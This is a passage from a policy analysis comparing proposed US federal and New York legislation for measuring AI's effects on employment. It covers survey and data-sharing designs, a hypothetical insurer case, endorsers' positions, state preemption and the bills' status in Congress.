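The JOLTS sample would have to grow a great deal. If about 8,000 workplaces complete the survey in a month, that is an average of 160 per state to describe hiring in 23 major occupational groups and every industry. S. 4742 authorises "such sums as may be necessary" but sets no amount.

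The bill also requires a household survey of how people spend their time, including their use of digital tools at work, and long-term surveys that follow the same people. BLS would start a new group for the long-term surveys every ten years, a much shorter interval than the one between its two existing youth cohorts, which began in 1979 and 1997. Unlike quarterly counts of layoffs, these surveys could show whether people who lost work to AI recovered their earnings five years later.

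The bill would make AI a long-term subject of BTOS, the Census Bureau's business survey, with quarterly results for up to ten years. The questions would cover changes in hiring, separations and openings "associated with" AI. Businesses answering them would again be attributing these changes to AI, though in a weaker sense.

The Labor and Commerce departments would then publish an annual report "overlaying" industry-level BTOS data with figures on jobs. The report might show that hiring had slowed in industries where AI use had grown. But the bill does not require the departments to link individual businesses' answers to payroll records, and adding that requirement would probably improve the bill more than any new survey question.

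S. 3339 would add AI questions to five surveys within a year, including BTOS and the CPS. The questions would cover the type of AI, how intensively people use it and how it changes their work. The CPS is the most promising of the five because it returns to the same addresses a year later, so researchers could compare how workers who used AI fared with how similar workers who didn't use it fared. Its small sample would still be a limit, and S. 3339 authorises no extra money for the survey questions.

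### Voluntary data sharing in the PREPARE Act

Five months before Warner and Budd introduced S. 4476, another bill, S. 3339, proposed that AI companies voluntarily send usage data to BLS. The two programmes are so similar that Congress would hardly need both, and the older bill is better designed on several points.

It expressly protects submissions under the federal law on confidential statistics and cites the paragraph of the Freedom of Information Act that S. 4476 omits. It bars the use of the data in regulatory enforcement or antitrust cases. It authorises $7 million over five fiscal years, while S. 4476 authorises no funding. The data must come with a description of sources, methods and known gaps, and BLS would have to develop ways to correct for companies that don't take part. Congress would receive a report on participation rates and data quality within two years.

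The older bill, S. 3339, also covers "anonymized" data, which need not be totals. A company might be able to share records on individual users with the identifying details removed, and BLS could then make its own tables by occupation or industry. Under S. 4476, BLS would receive finished statistics and would have to use each company's categories. But records on individuals are riskier to share, and S. 3339 has none of S. 4476's detailed limits on what a company may send, leaving much of this to agreements between the Labor Department and each company.

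Companies that agreed could appear on a public list of participants. Some might value the publicity, and the list would give readers a better idea of which companies' customers the published figures described. BLS would publish results at least every six months unless the Secretary decided that publication would do more harm than good.

S. 4476 is more specific about the data it covers, while S. 3339 gives AI use by occupation only as an example of what BLS might publish. A combined bill could take the list of data from S. 4476 and the confidentiality, funding and quality rules from S. 3339.

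### Occupations, forecasts and the Research Hub

S. 3339 would also have the Census Bureau test a new series on how workers move between jobs, covering at least 15 occupations that AI may affect. The Bureau could draw on payroll companies' data and on state wage records that include job titles. The first results would be due 18 months after enactment, unless the Bureau found the series impractical or too expensive and explained why.

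For a list of at least 15 occupations, the Labor Department or another body would forecast employment two, four and eight years ahead. Each forecast would be a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile, so the true figure should fall inside about 60% of the time. The department would later grade the results with a "proper scoring rule", a formula under which forecasters expect the best score by giving their honest view. The bill does not choose a formula. A common one for a range from l to u, when the true figure x falls below it, is

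score = (u − l) + 5(l − x)

A forecast's score is the width of its range plus five times the distance by which the true number falls outside it, and a lower score is better. Suppose a forecast for an occupation is 1.2 million to 1.4 million jobs and the true number is 1.15 million. The score is 200,000 + 5 × 50,000 = 450,000. A rival forecast of 1.1 million to 1.4 million would score only 300,000, because its range is wider but includes the true number. A record of such scores would help Congress decide whose warnings about AI and jobs to believe.

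The same bill would write the Labor Department's AI Workforce Research Hub into law. The Trump administration called for the hub in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and S. 3339 repeats the plan's list of the hub's duties almost word for word: recurring analyses, planning for different levels of AI impact, and advice on training and unemployment policy. The hub could borrow staff from other agencies, states and private companies, which would bring in scarce expertise but might place an AI company's employee in the office that studies AI's effects. The bill gives the hub no power to demand data, so its analyses would depend on the surveys and submissions produced under the other provisions. The hub would also have to use existing funds.

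### What witnesses asked the Senate for

Senators promoted S. 3339 at the July 2026 hearing of the employment subcommittee, which Banks chairs. Carol Rogers, who directs the Indiana Business Research Center, supported the bill and asked Congress to set common definitions so "we compare apples to apples", according to Roll Call. Common definitions matter because these bills use different tests, from "substantially due" to "related to".

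Palagashvili asked the government to add occupations to wage records, link business surveys to hiring, and produce a timely measure of new one-person businesses. Suppose an advertising agency dismisses a copywriter, who then uses AI to serve the same clients alone. An employer report would record the lost job but not the new business. If many people did this, a count of layoffs would overstate the damage, though it would not show whether they earned as much as before.

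Other witnesses worried more about careers than about total employment. Clark saw the main risk as the loss of jobs where people gain experience. Justin Heck of Opportunity@Work, a group that promotes hiring by skill, said companies that automate the demanding parts of jobs may lose the training that produces their future managers. Neither AI usage data nor layoff reports would show this. The proposed series on moves between jobs might, for example by showing that fewer claims clerks were becoming claims adjusters.

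### An insurer that stops replacing clerks

Marlow, a hypothetical publicly traded insurer, has 200 claims clerks in Albany, New York. In January 2028 it starts using a general-purpose AI model to read claims and draft replies. During the year 24 clerks quit, and Marlow replaces none of them. It hires three people to run the new system. It also sells fewer policies, so without AI it would have needed only 190 clerks and would have replaced 14 of the 24 who quit. AI therefore accounts for 14 of the 24 empty posts, although Marlow does not know that number.

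Under S. 4476, the federal database might show more AI interactions in New York for writing and analysis. If Marlow's contract allowed anyone to report its use, that use would be a tiny part of the total. The database would not show the empty posts.

Marlow has laid nobody off, so neither the layoff notices in any state nor the statement in S. 3339 would record anything. Unemployment claims would probably show nothing either, since people who quit usually can't claim benefits.

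Under S. 3108, Marlow would report no layoffs, up to three hires and between zero and 24 unfilled posts. It would report all 24 if it considered AI a substantial reason for every decision, and none if it decided that falling sales were the main reason. New York's act would make a report of zero harder to defend, because AI need only be part of the reason, but a report of 24 would overstate the true effect by 10 posts. The state would publish its analysis by the end of June 2029.

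The monthly survey in the AI DATA Act would record that the clerks left and were not replaced if it happened to sample the Albany office. Across many insurers, it could show within a few months that hiring of claims clerks was falling, while BTOS showed AI use rising. That would be good early evidence of a change, and Marlow would not have to judge the cause, but falling sales could have produced the same pattern.

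Linking survey answers to payroll records comes closest to measuring AI's effect on jobs, and it doesn't require employers to attribute job losses to AI themselves. If the Census Bureau matched Marlow's BTOS answers to its payroll, researchers would see an insurer that adopted AI and ended the year with 21 fewer people. They could compare it with insurers that had similar sales and had not adopted AI. If those firms shrank by about 5%, the difference would suggest an effect close to the true one. A single comparison would prove little, since Marlow might differ from the others in ways the records don't show, but hundreds of comparisons could give a fair estimate for the industry.

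S. 4476 could add detail to that estimate, such as which tasks AI had taken on, but the bill is a poor substitute for the estimate itself. The table compares the main designs and gives their status as of early December 2026.

| Design | Who reports | Compulsory? | What it would record | Main way it could fail | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4476 | AI providers and some business or public customers | No | AI interactions by task, place, age and time | Important users are missing; no jobs data | Introduced April 2026; sent to committee |
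| S. 3108 | Public companies, federal agencies and some private companies | Yes, but no penalty | AI-related layoffs, hires, unfilled posts and retraining, each quarter | Employers misjudge or misstate AI's role | Introduced November 2025; sent to committee |
| S. 3339, data sharing | AI developers, deployers and other private bodies | No | Anonymised data on AI adoption and use | Few companies take part | Introduced December 2025 |
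| S. 3339, layoff statement | Employers that must give federal notice of mass layoffs | Yes | AI's estimated share of job losses | Misses closures and reduced hiring | Part of the same bill |
| S. 4742 | Sampled employers and households | Government must run the surveys; no new duty to answer | Hiring by occupation, AI use, time use and careers | Small samples; no link between a firm's AI use and its payroll | Introduced June 2026; sent to committee |
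| New York AI Labor Information Act | Public companies and businesses with more than 50 employees | Yes, up to $500 a day for not reporting | Jobs, hours and unfilled posts affected by AI, and how firms use it | Broad test of cause; zeros are easy to report | Passed both houses; no signature or veto found by late November |
| State layoff notices | Employers planning mass layoffs | Yes in Connecticut and California; unclear in New York | Whether AI or other technology played a part | Employers don't disclose it; reduced hiring is missed | In use in New York and Connecticut; California from July 2027 |

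## Supporters, objections and progress in Congress

Warner and Budd named nine supporters when they announced S. 4476. Four of the nine run chatbots whose data the programme would collect. Warner's office published statements from five of the supporters. Wall gave Google's reasons separately in *Google Supports Bipartisan Bills to Prepare U.S. Workforce for AI Transition*.

| Endorser | What it is | Reason it gave |
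|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AI provider | Better understanding of AI deployment, productivity and new jobs |
| Business Software Alliance | Trade group for software companies | Much the same, through voluntary sharing |
| OpenAI | AI provider | Policy based on evidence; benefits that are widely shared |
| Google | AI provider | Data on where jobs are changing and retraining is working |
| Alliance for Secure AI | AI safety advocacy group | Preparation for job losses |
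| SeedAI | Non-profit that works on AI policy | Too little data to choose the right response |
| Anthropic | AI provider | None in the announcement |
| SCSP Action Program | Advocacy group linked to a think tank on technology and national security | None in the announcement |
| Erik Brynjolfsson | Stanford economist | None in the announcement |

### Productivity and displacement

Microsoft wants data that help people understand "AI deployment, productivity gains, and the creation of new jobs". The Business Software Alliance, to which Microsoft belongs, used almost the same words. Neither mentioned job losses, nor did OpenAI. Wall was a little more cautious, writing that Google expects AI to drive growth but that "this progress is not guaranteed".

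The Alliance for Secure AI had the opposite concern. Its chief executive, Steinhauser, expects layoffs to grow as companies adopt AI, and wants data so that lawmakers can prepare for them. He called the bill a first step and said, "Transparency is key, but we cannot stop there." Joshua New of SeedAI took no side on whether AI will create or destroy jobs, but said there isn't enough data to understand how it is changing work.

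The bill can attract both camps because people can support counting AI interactions without taking a view about jobs. But the listed data would disappoint both, since they don't measure productivity or layoffs. They also wouldn't show where retraining is working, though Wall may not expect them to, because Google endorsed five other bills to assess AI's economic impact along with this one.

### What the companies might gain

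No company has cited commercial benefit as a reason for supporting S. 4476, but the bill's terms suggest several. Taking part would cost little for a company that already analyses its own logs, and staying out would carry no federal penalty. The published figures would not name the company, and they would show what people use AI for, which is better publicity than a list of the jobs AI has replaced. Companies could also cite the voluntary programme when arguing against a compulsory one.

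Some evidence suggests that the companies aren't simply trying to avoid mandates. Google also endorsed S. 3339, which would make employers, including Google, estimate the share of their mass layoffs caused by AI. The American Bazaar (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted Congress to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models. However, Google's list of 24 bills omits S. 3108, which would require quarterly reports, though this doesn't prove that Google opposes it.

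Brynjolfsson has a different interest, since he would presumably use the federal database in his research, as he has used Anthropic's data.

None of the companies has promised in a published statement to submit data, and whether they would do so matters more than their motives. Meta, Amazon and xAI, which also have widely used AI products, are not on the list of supporters. If Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all took part, the database would cover a large part of the chatbot market from the start, but if only Anthropic and OpenAI did, it would mostly contain figures that researchers can already download.

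### Voluntary or compulsory reporting

The main arguments for voluntary reporting are speed, cost and confidentiality. Several large providers already support the programme, so the Labor Department would have willing partners. A compulsory programme would need rules on who must report, what records they must keep and how officials would check them, and companies that objected could sue. Voluntary reporting also spares small firms a new form and lets providers keep their promises about customers' data.

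The speed advantage is smaller than it looks, because the Senate text would still require the department to set task categories by regulation, which could easily take longer than the 180 days allowed. But companies could help test the categories in the meantime, and would have less reason to if they were fighting the rule in court.

The objection to the bill is that companies would have too much control over the results. Each would decide whether to take part, when to report and which breakdowns were feasible. A provider whose customers were rapidly automating clerical work could stay out, and readers of the database would see no sign of it. Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab had already found AI companies' data imperfect and asked for better information, FedScoop reported in March. They were discussing data that companies had chosen to publish, not S. 4476, but reporting under the bill would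 also be voluntary.

Participation under S. 4476 would be voluntary, as it is in most BLS surveys, but the participants would also select themselves. In its surveys, BLS chooses whom to ask and knows who refused, which lets it adjust the results.

Voluntary reporting is easier to defend for AI use than for layoffs. Anthropic and OpenAI have published usage data without being legally required to, whereas in the first year that New York asked about automation on layoff notices, no employer said automation had played a part. Warner sponsors bills of both kinds, so he evidently sees room for both. Congress could also start with voluntary reporting and review it after two years, but S. 4476 has no review date.

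### Objections and general views

No published opposition to S. 4476 has been found, but this is weak evidence of agreement because the bill has received little attention. It is also unclear whether any union, privacy group or general employers' association has taken a position on the bill, though many have views on AI reporting in general or on other bills.

Unions have tended to ask for more than data. Several support New York's compulsory employer reports. In September 2026 the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers endorsed Sen. Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), which would tax large technology companies to help workers through the transition. Randi Weingarten, president of the teachers' federation, argued for "law and regulation, not just unbridled markets". Sean O'Brien of the Teamsters praised the bill for "putting working people at the table". S. 4476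 raises no money and reserves no role for workers or unions, so unions might well consider it inadequate, though this is a guess based on their statements about other proposals.

Privacy groups could object to collecting data on what people ask chatbots, even in combined form, or they could welcome the bill's limits on disclosure. The Center for Democracy and Technology urged AI companies in 2024 to share more data with researchers, which suggests that some people who work on privacy find the idea acceptable.

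Economists have mostly asked for better government surveys. In September 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) led a letter to the Labor Department from more than 40 economists and policy experts. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Is AI Killing Jobs?*, the signatories included four Nobel laureates, and advocates wanted larger samples, higher response rates and more frequent tracking of the tasks that make up jobs. The economist Anders Humlum suggested asking which industries use AI most and how much employers spend on it. S. 4476 does not list industry or spending among the data to be collected. Its task data could help track how jobs change, but only for tasks that people give to AI.

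At the July 2026 Senate hearing, Palagashvili said measurement should be "resilient across several possible futures", Roll Call reported. The need for resilience is a good reason not to rely on any single source.

S. 3108 has drawn more direct criticism. Kertai (2025) argued in *The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act Will Only Create Confusion* that the bill's vague criteria would produce inconsistent data, encourage a misleading story about AI layoffs and stigmatise the technology. ARI welcomed the bill. Its executive director, Eric Gastfriend, said that without knowing where jobs are disappearing and appearing, "we can't train American workers for the jobs of the future".

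Kertai's criticism helps the case for S. 4476, which would not require employers to decide whether AI caused a layoff. But part of it applies to both bills. If the Labor Department left "interaction" as vague as S. 3108 leaves "substantially due", companies' figures would not be comparable under S. 4476 either.

### "Reduce fragmentation across States"

S. 4476 contains no clause that would preempt, or override, state law. Its sixth finding could suggest preemption, because it states that a federal framework can "establish a consistent national baseline" and "reduce fragmentation across States".

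Courts can find preemption without such a clause if federal rules are so thorough that they leave no room for state rules, if a company cannot obey both, or if a state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. S. 4476 is far too limited to meet the first condition. A company could also easily comply with both laws by filing a compulsory report in New York and voluntarily sending data to Washington.

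The sixth finding meaningfully supports only the argument about obstruction. A company that wanted to avoid New York's report could say that Congress chose a voluntary national system and that a state mandate defeats that choice. This argument is weak because a "baseline" normally means a minimum on which states can build, and the bill's statement that nobody has to submit data applies only to its own programme. The ban on adverse inferences likewise restrains only federal agencies. Congress could remove the remaining doubt by adding a sentence that preserves state law.

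The bill could make state data collection less fragmented without overriding state laws. States might adopt the federal task categories for their own studies, or decide they no longer need to collect data on AI use. But the layoff-notice laws in Connecticut and California cover whether AI contributed to job cuts, which the federal database wouldn't, so S. 4476 would give those states little reason to repeal them.

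The phrase attracts suspicion because of a much larger fight over whether the federal government should override state AI laws. President Trump has urged Congress to do so, and in December 2025 he signed an executive order aimed at those laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal move towards preemption since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Anthropic argued in June that Congress should not block state rules until it had set federal standards.

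On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on the use or deployment of models. Trahan's office said a California law on disclosing training data is one that the draft would displace.

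Under that division, New York's employer reports and the questions in layoff notices would probably survive, because they concern how employers use AI. Critics fear that the preemption would override more state law in practice. Brad Carson, ARI's president, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum.

Steinhauser also opposed the preemption in the House draft five weeks after he endorsed S. 4476, so he apparently doesn't regard the Senate bill as a threat to state laws. His view could change if Congress combined the two. The House draft has its own provisions on layoffs and on federal monitoring of AI's effects on the labour market, according to *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*, a guide for employers by the law firm Fisher Phillips. It is unclear whether those provisions overlap with S. 4476, but they make the draft an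 obvious place to add it. The sponsors' phrase about fragmentation would then appear beside a clause that does override state law.

### The record in Congress

The Senate referred S. 4476 to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on 30 April 2026, the day the bill was introduced. In July, Budd was still the only co-sponsor and the bill had no companion in the House, according to American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*. OpenAI restated its support on 5 October. The referral was still the last listed action on that date, so the committee had not held a markup, the meeting at which it would amend the bill and vote on it, and the full Senate had not voted. There is no sign that this changed in November or early December.

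The committee has shown more interest in S. 3339. Banks and John Hickenlooper, the employment subcommittee's senior Democrat and one of the bill's four co-sponsors, promoted it at the July hearing. Roll Call's account of the hearing does not mention S. 4476. Since S. 3339 already includes voluntary data sharing, its supporters have little reason to spend time on a second programme.

S. 3108 has also moved slightly further because it now has a House version. Steven Horsford, a Nevada Democrat, introduced it on 19 June with Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and James Moylan, a Republican from Guam (Rep. Steven Horsford, *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs*, 2026).

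The current Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. S. 4476 would have to pass both chambers in identical form and get the president's signature in the four weeks after 5 December. The Senate can pass an uncontroversial bill in minutes if no senator objects, and the House can also move quickly. Sponsors of small bills more often try to attach them to year-end legislation that Congress has to pass, such as a spending bill. Nothing suggests that Warner and Budd have managed this.

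If the bill lapses, a member of the new Congress would have to reintroduce it. It would get a new number, go back to committee and need its co-sponsors to sign on again. The sponsors could then fix the citation in the secrecy provision, add funding and say plainly that state laws remain in force.

Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, expects many members of the new Congress to want strict AI rules, but notes that any bill could face a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. The administration should be more willing to sign a voluntary data programme than most AI bills, but the programme may get little attention if members want stronger measures.

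Delay would reduce the amount of past data that companies could give researchers. If Congress enacted a new version on 1 July 2027, the department's regulations would be due on 28 December. Under the two-year limit, a company that first chose to submit on 1 January 2028 could provide data only from January 2026 onward. Each additional year of delay would remove another year from the start of the record, unless Congress lengthened the limit or companies had already published the figures.
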